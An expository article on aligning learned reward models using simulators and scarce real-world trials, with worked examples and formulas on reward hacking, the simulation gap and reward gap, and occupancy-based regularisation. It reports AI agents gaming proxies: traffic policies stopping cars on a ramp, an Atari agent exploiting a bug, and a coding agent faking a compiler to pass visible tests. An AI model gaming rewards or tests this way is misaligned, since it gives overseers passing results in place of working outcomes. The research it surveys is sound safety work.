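# Aligning a Learned Reward Model with Simulation and Limited Real-World Trials

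## Proxy rewards, simulators and real trials

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by reward. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. Engineers use the method for applications such as robot arms, traffic control and language models. Two substitutions usually make it practical. The agent practises in a simulator, because real experience is slow, expensive or dangerous. Its score is a proxy for what the designers want, because a program can seldom measure that directly at every step. Either substitution can go wrong, so engineers usually run the trained agent in the real world a few times and change something if it behaves badly.

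### Policies, returns and occupancy

The standard mathematical framework is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. For an automated car, the state might be the positions and speeds of the car and its neighbours, and the action might be an acceleration. A reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state-action pair. The agent chooses actions using a policy $\pi$, which gives a probability to each possible action in each state. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

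Training aims at a high return, which is reward accumulated over time with later steps counting for less. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write the return of a policy as

$$J(\pi,R) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the runs that the policy produces, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward a hundred steps away carries about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The factor $1-\gamma$ in front makes all the weights add up to one, so the return in this form is a weighted average of rewards and not a running total.

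There is a second way to compute the same number, and much of the theory rests on it. Instead of going through the steps in order, collect all the steps at which the agent was in state $s$ and took action $a$. They all earn the same reward, $R(s,a)$. Their combined weight is the occupancy measure of that pair, $\mu_\pi(s,a)$: how often the policy visits it, with later visits discounted. Adding up over all pairs gives

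$$J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

which is the average reward under the occupancy measure. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and that a car spends one step approaching a junction and then stands still for ever. The approach has weight 0.1, and standing still has the remaining 0.9. If the reward is 20 for the approach and 28 for every later step, the return is $0.1 \times 20 + 0.9 \times 28 = 27.2$, and the long sum comes to the same figure.

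The occupancy measure depends on the policy and on how the environment responds to it, but not on the reward function. An inaccurate simulator therefore causes errors in the first factor in the sum, the occupancy measure, and a reward function that poorly represents the designers' wishes causes errors in the second. A chatbot that answers a single prompt is a simple special case in which the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and there are no later rewards to discount.

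### The true objective and its substitutes

The true objective, or true reward, is a reward function that captures what the designers want and that the agent cannot observe directly. Often nobody can write it down in full. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose true reward would have to cover arrival time, comfort, traffic law and more. Many of these are hard to measure, and all of them must be weighed against each other. Designers therefore train the agent on a proxy reward.

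A proxy can be a handwritten formula or a reward model, which is a function, usually a neural network, fitted to data such as human comparisons or measured outcomes. A formula tends to fail when an agent does something its author did not foresee, while a reward model tends to fail on behaviour unlike anything in its training data.

Comparisons are popular as data because people find it easier to pick the better of two runs than to give either a score. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, set out the usual procedure. A judge sees two trajectories, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, each a record of states and actions from start to finish. The reward model $\hat r$ gives each a total, $\hat r(\tau)$. The Bradley-Terry model then turns the difference between the totals into a probability that the judge prefers the first:

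$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(\tau_1)-\hat r(\tau_2))}}$$

Equal totals give a probability of 50%. Fitting means adjusting $\hat r$ until the probabilities match people's choices. The cross-entropy loss measures the mismatch. For each judgement, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice.

Two recordings show an automated car at a motorway junction. In A it merges into the traffic, and in B it waits on the slip road. An untrained reward model gives A a total of 1 and B a total of 2, which implies a 27% chance that a judge prefers A. Eight of ten judges prefer A, so the loss over their judgements is about 11.1. The loss is lowest, at about 5.0, when the model gives A an 80% chance, which requires A's total to exceed B's by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. Training adjusts the totals until A's exceeds B's by roughly that much, while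 fitting thousands of other pairs at the same time.

This formula depends only on the difference between the two totals. Adding 100 to both leaves every prediction unchanged, so comparisons can rank A above B without showing whether either is any good. The formula also implies that when judges disagree, the two options are close in value. If all ten judges had preferred A, the loss would have kept falling as A's total moved further above B's, and something other than the data would have had to limit the gap.

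### Cars that block the slip road

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) presents a set of test environments in which a plausible proxy reward leads an agent to behave in ways its designers don't want. The best known, which will recur as an example, is a motorway with an on-ramp, run in the traffic simulator Flow. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. A learned policy controls the acceleration of a few automated cars. The designers want short commutes and smooth driving, but the reward is the mean speed of all the cars.

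Mean speed is a sensible choice when people are driving, because fast traffic and short journeys then go together. In the experiment, policies with small neural networks behaved well, merging their cars and slowing the motorway a little. Policies with larger networks scored higher on the proxy by keeping the automated cars stopped on the ramp, so that nobody on the motorway had to brake for merging traffic.

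In an invented example, twenty cars are on the motorway and one automated car is on the ramp. If it merges, all twenty-one slow to 25 metres per second, so the mean speed is 25. If it stops, the other twenty continue at 30 and the mean over all twenty-one is 600/21, or about 28.6, so stopping scores higher on the proxy. If every car has three kilometres to travel, merging leads to twenty-one journeys of 120 seconds, or 2,520 seconds in total. With stopping, the twenty drivers take 100 seconds each, or 2,000 in total, plus however long the last car waits on the ramp. Once that wait passes 520 seconds, stopping gives the worse total, which keeps growing. An observer who left after two minutes would have counted only 2,120 seconds for stopping and judged the blocked ramp an improvement on the true objective too, so the length of a trial matters here as well as the number of trials.

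Laidlaw and colleagues later reran the example and scored several policies on the true reward, where less negative is better. A policy trained directly on the true reward scored about −930, and one that imitated the human-driving model scored −2,280. The policy trained on mean speed scored about −57,000, some twenty-five times worse than the imitation policy. The imitation policy serves as the reference policy, a known, acceptable baseline for judging the trained one. In this literature, reward hacking means that optimising the proxy makes a policy do worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

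These cars are simulated, and the same program computes the experiment's "true" reward using a second formula. This is convenient for research because the right answer is always available. Because the policy is trained and tested in the same simulated world, the benchmark isolates one of the two substitutions, that of a proxy reward for the true one.

In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained a controller for a real motorway, I-24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to damp the stop-and-go waves that waste fuel. They wanted to cut the energy use of the traffic as a whole. Their proxy reward scored, at every step, the energy use of the automated car and the 24 simulated cars behind it, along with the automated car's squared acceleration. They saw that an agent could do well on both measures by stopping or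 by leaving a very large gap, so they added penalties for gaps outside a set range and for long gaps within it. In simulation, with 4% of the vehicles automated, fuel savings exceeded 15% on stretches with many waves. The larger gaps also reduced the number of vehicles getting through, and the reward has no separate term for this effect. Designers who anticipate exploits like the blocked ramp still have to decide which side effects to penalize and which to accept.

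### Train, test, correct

Put together, the work runs in a loop:

1. Engineers choose a proxy, by formula or by fitting a reward model, and train a policy on it in the simulator.
2. They run the policy in the real environment a few times. Each run whose outcome someone measures or judges is a real trial. If they also run the simulator from the same starting conditions, it is a paired trial.
3. They compare what happened with what the simulator predicted, and with what they wanted.
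4. They correct the reward, or the simulator, or both.
5. They retrain, and go back to the second step.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe how designers usually develop a reward. They write one, train on it, watch the result and edit the reward by hand. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this process can eventually work, but that it is slow and improvised and requires expertise that many specialists in medicine or public policy lack. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) compare roboticists to gamblers, because roboticists stake real runs on a simulator's predictions and revise their trust in it as results come in.

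The fourth step is harder than it looks, because a disappointing trial does not by itself reveal which substitution failed. Write $\tilde R$ for the proxy and $R$ for the true reward, on a common scale. The distance between what the simulator promised and what the designers got splits in two:

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi,\tilde R) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi,R) = \big(J_{\text{sim}}(\pi,\tilde R) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi,\tilde R)\big) + \big(J_{\text{real}}(\pi,\tilde R) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi,R)\big)$$

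The first bracket is the simulation gap, the difference in return between simulator and reality under one fixed reward. The second is the reward gap, the difference between proxy return and true return in one fixed environment. Suppose the simulator forecasts a mean speed of 28.6 metres per second for the ramp-blocking policy. If the road trial gives 28 and a long queue on the ramp, the simulator was nearly right and the reward needs fixing. If it gives 20 because impatient drivers swerve round the stationary car and force their way in, the simulator mispredicted how drivers behave, regardless of whether the reward is good. Engineers have to measure both the proxy and the outcome they care about on the road to tell these cases apart. The two gaps can also have opposite signs and cancel, so the total gap can be small even when both the simulator and the reward are wrong.

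Real trials also can't reveal reward errors for states and actions the policy never visits. The reward gap is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the real-world occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ times the error $\tilde R(s,a) - R(s,a)$, so unvisited pairs have zero weight. Retraining leads the policy to visit new pairs, but the trials that justified the last correction were run with the old policy.

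### Why real trials are few

The obvious remedy would be to run more trials, but in most fields researchers can run only a few. Lichtlé and colleagues trained their controller in about six hours on 90 processors, while a test on the road took far more preparation. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a survey, describes how the CIRCLES consortium put 100 automated cars on the I-24 in November 2022, on a stretch where nearly 300 roadside cameras recorded the traffic. The consortium planned for several months and trained more than 150 drivers for five mornings of rush-hour driving, which were shared among several kinds of controller. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang and colleagues, 2024), which reports on the learned controllers in that test, and *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) both describe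 it as the largest of its kind up to 2023.

Laboratory robots are cheaper, but each trial still takes a person's time. Few trials can run side by side, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) notes that someone often has to log each outcome by hand and reset the scene. *R2S-Eval* (2026) timed operators as they tested six robot policies and found that their hours rose roughly in proportion to the number of trials. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) has to spread a budget of 100 trials over changes in camera angle, table height and object position.

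Hardware also wears out, and some trials could hurt someone. The I-24 controller has a hard-coded rule that overrides the learned policy and brakes at full force whenever a collision is less than about six seconds away. This precaution makes a road trial possible, but it also means the trial tests the policy and the rule together. Language models mostly avoid the danger and wear, but careful human judgement of a response still takes time and money, and training can generate responses far faster than anyone can read them.

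Mahboob and colleagues point out that simulation produces data quickly and cheaply while real data stay scarce, and that adding simulated data does not bring a proportional gain in knowledge about real data. This raises the question of what a small number of real trials can establish about a reward, and what they can repair.

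## Where proxy and true objective come apart

When a trial disappoints, the simulation gap is the part of the error attributed to the simulator, and the reward gap is the part attributed to the proxy. The size of each depends on which is computed first.

### Four returns, two ways to split the error

A policy has four returns, because engineers can run it in two environments and score each run with two rewards. Here is an invented case on a scale of 0 to 100:

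| | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator** | 90 | 45 |
| **Reality** | 78 | 40 |

The proxy reward in simulation was 90, but the true reward in reality was 40, so the total error is 50. We can split this error into a simulation gap and a reward gap by changing the environment and the reward one at a time, in either order. Changing the environment first gives a proxy reward of 78 in reality, so the simulation gap under the proxy is 12 and the reward gap in reality is 38. Changing the reward first gives a true reward of 45 in simulation, so the reward gap in simulation is 45 and the simulation gap under the true reward is 5.

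The policy's occupancy measures in the two environments, $\mu_{\text{sim}}$ and $\mu_{\text{real}}$, show why. Changing the environment first means adding and subtracting $\sum\mu_{\text{real}}\tilde R$, which gives

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\text{sim}}\tilde R-\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\text{real}}R=\sum_{s,a}(\mu_{\text{sim}}-\mu_{\text{real}})\tilde R+\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\text{real}}(\tilde R-R)$$

Changing the reward first means adding and subtracting $\sum\mu_{\text{sim}}R$ instead, so the proxy's errors carry the weights of the simulated run. The two reward gaps, 45 and 38, therefore differ by

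$$\sum_{s,a}(\mu_{\text{sim}}-\mu_{\text{real}})(\tilde R-R)=7$$

and so do the two simulation gaps, 12 and 5. This shared term is large when the simulator exaggerates how often the policy reaches the very situations that the proxy overrates. It is zero if either the simulator or the proxy is exact.

Neither split is the correct one. For this policy, a perfect simulator alone would remove 12 points of the error, and a perfect reward alone would remove 45. These add up to 57, more than the total error of 50, because either repair would remove the same 7 points. Changing the environment first is easier in practice, since a recorded real trial can supply both the 78 and the 40.

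Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, derive a limit on the total error from errors at single steps. For a return whose weights add up to one, it reads

$$\big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi,\tilde R)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi,R)\big|\le\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{real}}}\Big[\,|\tilde R-R|+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)}\,\lVert P_{\text{sim}}-P_{\text{real}}\rVert_1\Big]$$

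where $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and the double bars add up the absolute differences in probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, a proxy that is wrong by 0.01 everywhere adds at most 0.01 to the error. A simulator that misplaces 1% of the probability at every step can add up to 0.99, nearly the whole scale, because one wrong step can put the agent in the wrong place for all the later ones. That is a worst case, but it explains why a simulator can look accurate step by step and still mislead.

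### Omitted terms and wrong weights

The simplest fault in a proxy is a missing term. In one environment used by Pan and colleagues, COVID-19 spreads through a simulated population modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day the policy sees test results and raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing on a five-stage scale. The true reward covers health, the economy and the political cost of restrictions, but the proxy omits the political cost. Policies with larger neural networks imposed restrictions earlier than those with smaller ones, and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. They did better on the two terms in the proxy but worse on the true reward, because strict rules have a political cost when the public sees few signs of illness.

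A proxy can also include the right terms but weigh them wrongly. One of the traffic proxies penalises lane changes too lightly, and the true reward again fell as networks grew. Suppose the true reward counts a lane change as ten seconds of delay and the proxy counts it as one. A lane change that saves five seconds then gains four under the proxy and loses five under the true reward. If it saves less than one second or more than ten, the two rewards agree on whether to make it. A wrong weight only does harm if the agent can find trades that one reward favours and the other doesn't, which may be why several wrongly weighted proxies were harmless.

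When Pan and colleagues published their study in 2022, researchers had many examples of reward hacking but little systematic evidence about when it occurs. The team built nine proxies across four simulated environments and sorted them into three types. Misweighted proxies contain the right terms but give them the wrong weights. Proxies with an ontological error use a different measure of the same concept, such as speed instead of journey time. The team also puts the missing political cost in this category. Proxies with a scope error measure the right thing over too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. For each proxy, the team trained networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000 and scored the results on the true reward.

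| Environment | Type | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell in larger networks | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Acceleration penalty too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Misweighting | Health cost too small | No | No |
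| COVID-19 | Ontological | Political cost missing | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Misweighting | Movement penalty too small | No | No |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Ontological | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Ontological | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell abruptly at some network size, and Pan and colleagues call this abrupt fall a phase transition. Three of the four ontological proxies caused a fall, compared with one of the four misweighted proxies, but nine cases are too few to generalize from.

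Finer control and longer training also served as measures of capability, alongside network size. In the traffic environment, finer control over acceleration lowered the true return while the proxy return stayed roughly constant. In Riverraid, where the agent flies a plane up a river, one proxy penalised jerky movement too lightly. Longer training on it first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even though larger networks had done no harm. Greater capability sometimes helped. When the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving without shooting and the true reward was the game score, larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored more points.

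In the glucose environment, a policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and whether its behavior counts as an improvement depends on which objective the experimenters treat as true. Pan and colleagues used the patient's expected cost as the true reward and health risk as the proxy. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall at prices of \$1,350 for an emergency visit and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used the same simulator but treated health as the true objective and cost as the misleading proxy.

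Sudden drops are hard to predict from smaller networks, so Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could detect a bad policy without seeing the true reward. Their detectors measured how much a policy's actions differed from those of a trusted policy. Every detector did little better than chance (50%) on at least one task. A detector based on the average difference scored 89% on one traffic task but 53% on the task with the blocked ramp.

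Later work complicates the idea that more capable agents hack more. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents received a written specification and visible tests of single features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, but no model's gap reached zero. The gap also grew with program size, and near the top of the range it widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code.

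The hidden tests don't distinguish an agent that cheats from one that can't build the program. One agent clearly cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests. But a weak model that writes features that don't work together also shows a large gap, so part of the trend may reflect competence. The agents in *SpecBench* could also read what the user wanted, whereas the traffic policies received only a number. The hidden tests are also a proxy for what users need. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which returns to simple grid-world tests, reports that hacking persisted in models of up to 14 billion parameters and under changes to prompts and training settings. These results suggest that capability helps an agent pursue whatever its training rewards, which helps the designers only where that overlaps with what they want.

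### Missing physics and exploitable bugs

A simulator can be wrong because it has too little data from the places that matter or because its designers left something out. Dann and colleagues describe an agent that has to cross a plane from left to right through a narrow gap in a wall. A strong wind blows downwards in front of the gap and inside it. They first trained a simulator on data from an agent that moved at random. That agent seldom reached the gap, so the simulator predicted the wind there badly, even though any successful policy has to pass through it. More data from the gap corrected the simulator, though the "real" environment in this experiment is also a program. If engineers write a simulator by hand and leave out wind, more data will not help until someone adds wind to the simulator. A reward that a language model writes and tunes in simulation can fail on a real robot for similar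 reasons.

A simulator can also allow behavior that reality doesn't. In Riverraid, some agents trained to survive without shooting found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level. The game kept running, and the agent collected reward for every moment it survived.

This failure is hard to assign to one gap. In a version of the game without the bug, the plane would soon crash under such a policy. Suppose the policy's proxy return falls from 100 to 10, while its game score is 0 with the bug and 5 without it. Changing the environment first gives a simulation gap of 90 and a reward gap of 5, which attributes the failure mainly to the simulator. Changing the reward first gives a reward gap of 100 and a simulation gap of −5, which attributes it to the reward. Both attributions are reasonable, since engineers could remove the incentive by fixing the bug or by rewarding the agent for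 progress up the river.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 mostly first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour. They distinguish agents that satisfy a reward only literally from agents that break the intended limits of their environment, and note that the categories overlap somewhat.

### Reward models outside their training data

A reward model's errors outside its training data may stay hidden with one agent and appear with another. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a reward model and an agent together, with the reward model learning from comparisons of the agent's behaviour. A simulated judge made these comparisons using the true reward, so human error played no part. The researchers then froze the reward model, trained a new agent on it from scratch, and scored that agent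 on the true reward.

One test used a 20-by-20 grid split by a wall with a gap two cells wide. The true reward favoured staying in the inside half. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the training data included little from the outside half, where some reward models gave high scores to worthless cells. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. McKinney and colleagues then averaged five reward models, each fitted to a different resampling of the data. This partly cancelled random errors outside the training data, and every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents' performance barely changed, so it would not have shown that the averaged reward was better.

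The other main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Every reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons, but the original agents trained for between one and eight million steps. The original agents performed better when they trained for longer, but the new agents then performed worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained agent supplies comparisons almost entirely between good runs, so the reward model learns little about how to improve from bad running, where a new agent starts. They did not see this effect in a simpler grid world, and they caution that remedies that work in small experiments may not work in larger ones.

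Others have since found similar failures, though not everywhere. In *EvIL* (2024), new agents trained on the final reward learned from demonstrations ended with a negative score on a simulated ant and stalled below the best performance on three other bodies. Averaging several reward models and resetting the policy during reward learning helped. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), new agents usually did slightly worse on a walking task than agents trained alongside the reward, while on a four-legged body the outcome varied with the method and the amount of feedback. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used preferences to repair rewards and found that new policies trained reliably on them. Longer training did no harm in the traffic and pandemic environments, but eventually made the glucose policy worse.

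Averaging over training runs can hide a run in which the proxy and the true objective diverge. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports an experiment in which the reward model was frozen while the policy kept learning. In one run, the predicted return rose far above anything achievable and the true performance collapsed. This did not happen in the other runs, so the average barely changed.

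### Finding the fault

Training gives engineers the proxy return in the simulator, and a real trial gives them the true return in reality. To find the fault, they also need the true return in the simulator, the proxy return in reality, and a direct check of the simulator's motion predictions.

Researchers can measure the proxy return in reality by using the proxy to score recordings of the real trials. This takes no extra trials, but the recordings must include everything the proxy needs. In the blocked-ramp example, that means the speed of every car, so the automated car's own sensors would not be enough. If the proxy gives high scores to runs that people judged to be bad, the reward is at fault.

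People can also judge simulated runs, which gives the true return in the simulator before anyone takes a risk on the road. A viewer who watched the simulated ramp for long enough would notice the queue. But this test can miss any harm that the simulator leaves out.

Engineers can test the simulator without involving any reward by starting it from the recorded conditions of a real trial and feeding in the recorded actions. Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres per second brakes on a wet road. The simulator assumes that it slows by 4 metres per second every second, but the real car slows by only 3. After two seconds the simulated car has travelled 42 metres and the real one 44. By the time both have stopped, they have travelled 78 and 104 metres. Small errors build up in a long replay, and a policy that reacts to what it sees might have corrected some of them, so it helps to restart the simulator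 from the recorded state every few seconds. Replay also covers only what happened in the real trial, so it would not uncover the Riverraid bug unless the trial reached the situation that triggers it.

Reward models allow further checks. *ReWiND* (2025), which presents a reward model for robots, uses videos of failures, near-successes and successes to test whether the model ranks them in that order. This can expose a model trained only on good demonstrations. McKinney and colleagues' test with a new agent covers a wider range of behavior, since the agent is trained to get high scores, but the result also depends on how well that agent learns. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that judging a reward model by the policy it produces mixes the model's errors with the effects of the algorithm, the network and the amount of computing.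 If human approval is used both to train the model and to judge the result, the same mistakes can also affect both.

A single pass-or-fail result cannot replace these tests because it does not separate the simulation gap from the reward gap. Suppose a policy passes if its true return is at least 50. The policy in the table above scores 40 and fails, with a simulation gap of 12 and a reward gap of 38. It would also fail if its proxy return in reality were 42 instead of 78, but the simulation gap would then be 48 and the reward gap 2. In that second case, engineers who saw only the failure could spend weeks rewriting a reward that was nearly right.

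A pass can also mislead if the trial takes place where the proxy and the true objective reward the same behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that heads for the corner and a mouse that looks for cheese behave almost identically there, and both would pass trials with the cheese in its usual place. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes, always heading for the corner lowers the average return by at most 0.01. The paper's theorem shows that training which stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce a mouse that heads for the corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of later mazes, and each mistake lowers the return by more than 0.5, that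 mouse's average return will be more than 0.45 below the best possible.

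## Why a proxy that correlates with the objective fails under optimisation

The case for mean speed as a proxy rests on how people ordinarily drive. Most evidence for a proxy is likewise a correlation with the objective in ordinary behaviour. But training searches for the behaviour that scores highest on the proxy, which may be nothing like ordinary behaviour.

### Correlation under a reference policy

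Laidlaw and colleagues build their definitions on this observation. Take a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as a standard model of human driving, and compare the two rewards at the states and actions it visits. The proxy $\tilde R$ is an $r$-correlated proxy if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=r>0$$

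where $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with each state-action pair weighted by the reference policy's occupancy measure. In this notation, reward hacking means that a policy $\pi$ optimised for such a proxy has $J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)$. The proxy is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it does this.

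Both parts of the definition are needed. Without the correlation requirement, training an agent on $-R$ would count as reward hacking, although nobody would call $-R$ a proxy for $R$. The reference policy sets the threshold because designers whose trained policy does worse than it would have been better off keeping it.

An invented version of the blocked ramp shows how a high correlation can coexist with disaster. The reference policy almost never parks on the ramp:

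| Situation | Share of time under the reference policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic flows | 49.95% | 1 | 1 |
| Traffic is dense | 49.95% | −1 | −1 |
| A car parks on the ramp | 0.1% | 3 | −10 |

The proxy's correlation with the objective is 0.92, but a policy that always parks earns the highest possible proxy return, 3, and a true return of −10. The reference policy's true return is −0.01. The proxy's one serious error, overvaluing parking, hardly affects the correlation because it has a weight of one in a thousand, but optimisation raises that weight to one.

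In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave an earlier, stricter definition, calling a proxy "unhackable" if raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. Laidlaw and colleagues report that, according to that paper, only a rescaled copy of the true reward meets this condition. A designer who could write down such a copy would not need a proxy. Other proxies fail the condition because policies can randomise. Suppose three actions have true rewards of 0, 5 and 10 and proxy rewards of 0, 6 and 10. The proxy ranks them correctly, and full optimisation picks the best one. But a policy that takes the worst action 45% of the time and the best 55% of the time earns 5.5 on both rewards. Switching from that policy to the middle action raises the proxy return to 6 and lowers the true return to 5, so the proxy is hackable under this definition.

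### Measuring how far a policy has moved

If the danger lies in behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows, one remedy is to penalise the trained policy for moving away from it. This is called regularisation, and it needs a measure of distance. Two common ones compare occupancy measures:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi\ln\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\qquad\qquad \chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi\left(\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}-1\right)$$

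The KL and chi-squared divergences are both zero when the two policies behave identically, but they treat rare events differently. KL uses the logarithm of the ratio between the policies' probabilities, while chi-squared uses the ratio itself. Suppose a trained policy parks on the ramp 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. If the reference policy parks there one time in a thousand, the KL divergence is 0.37 and chi-squared is 9.8. If it parks there one time in a million, KL rises only to 1.06, while chi-squared rises to about 10,000. A KL penalty can therefore leave a policy fairly free to do things the reference policy almost never does.

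Language-model training usually applies its KL penalty to action probabilities, which are easy to compute. For a chatbot that gives a single response to a prompt, this is equivalent to penalising the divergence between occupancy measures, but the choice matters once actions have lasting consequences. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a glucose policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy because the proxy counts the cost of insulin. Its doses stay close to the reference at each step, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

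In an invented example of this, the reference policy skips a dose with probability 0.1% at each step, and the trained policy with probability 1%. A single skipped dose puts the patient permanently outside the healthy range. With $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted share of time outside the range rises from 9% under the reference policy to 50% under the trained one. The KL divergence between the policies' action probabilities, averaged over the run, is only 0.007, but the divergence between their state occupancies is 0.55.

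A stricter action penalty does not remove the problem in general. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on action probabilities, however scaled, there is an environment in which a policy improves the penalised objective and still earns less true reward than the reference policy. In their construction, the trained policy doubles a small chance of moving to a bad state. As that chance shrinks and the horizon lengthens, the action penalty approaches zero while the policy still spends extra time in the bad state.

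### What a correlation guarantees

With occupancy measures, a guarantee is possible. Let $g$ be the gain in proxy return over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the proxy, and let $\Delta$ be the gain in true return, in standard deviations of the true reward. For any policy that visits only state-action pairs the reference policy also visits, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

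The first step of the proof is to rescale both rewards to have mean zero and standard deviation one under the reference policy, then subtract $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. Under the reference policy, the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance $1-r^2$. A policy can raise its proxy return by exploiting this remainder, but the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how much. If a quantity has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ under one distribution, its mean under another is at most $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that limit must come from the true reward.

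Since nobody can maximise the true return directly, the agent maximises this lower bound instead. After dropping constants, the training objective is

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty. The method is called occupancy-regularised policy optimisation, or ORPO.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same assumption but treat it as a game. The agent picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary picks the worst true reward among all those that have correlation $r$ with the proxy. The agent maximises its return against that choice, which is why the method is called max-min. The adversary's best move has an exact formula, which gives

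$$\Delta\ \ge\ r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})-g^2}$$

Every reward the adversary may choose combines the proxy, with weight $r$, and a component uncorrelated with it, with weight $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. If the agent gains $g$ on the proxy, the proxy part contributes $r\,g$. The adversary chooses the uncorrelated part to penalise the change in behaviour that remains after subtracting the change required for the proxy gain.

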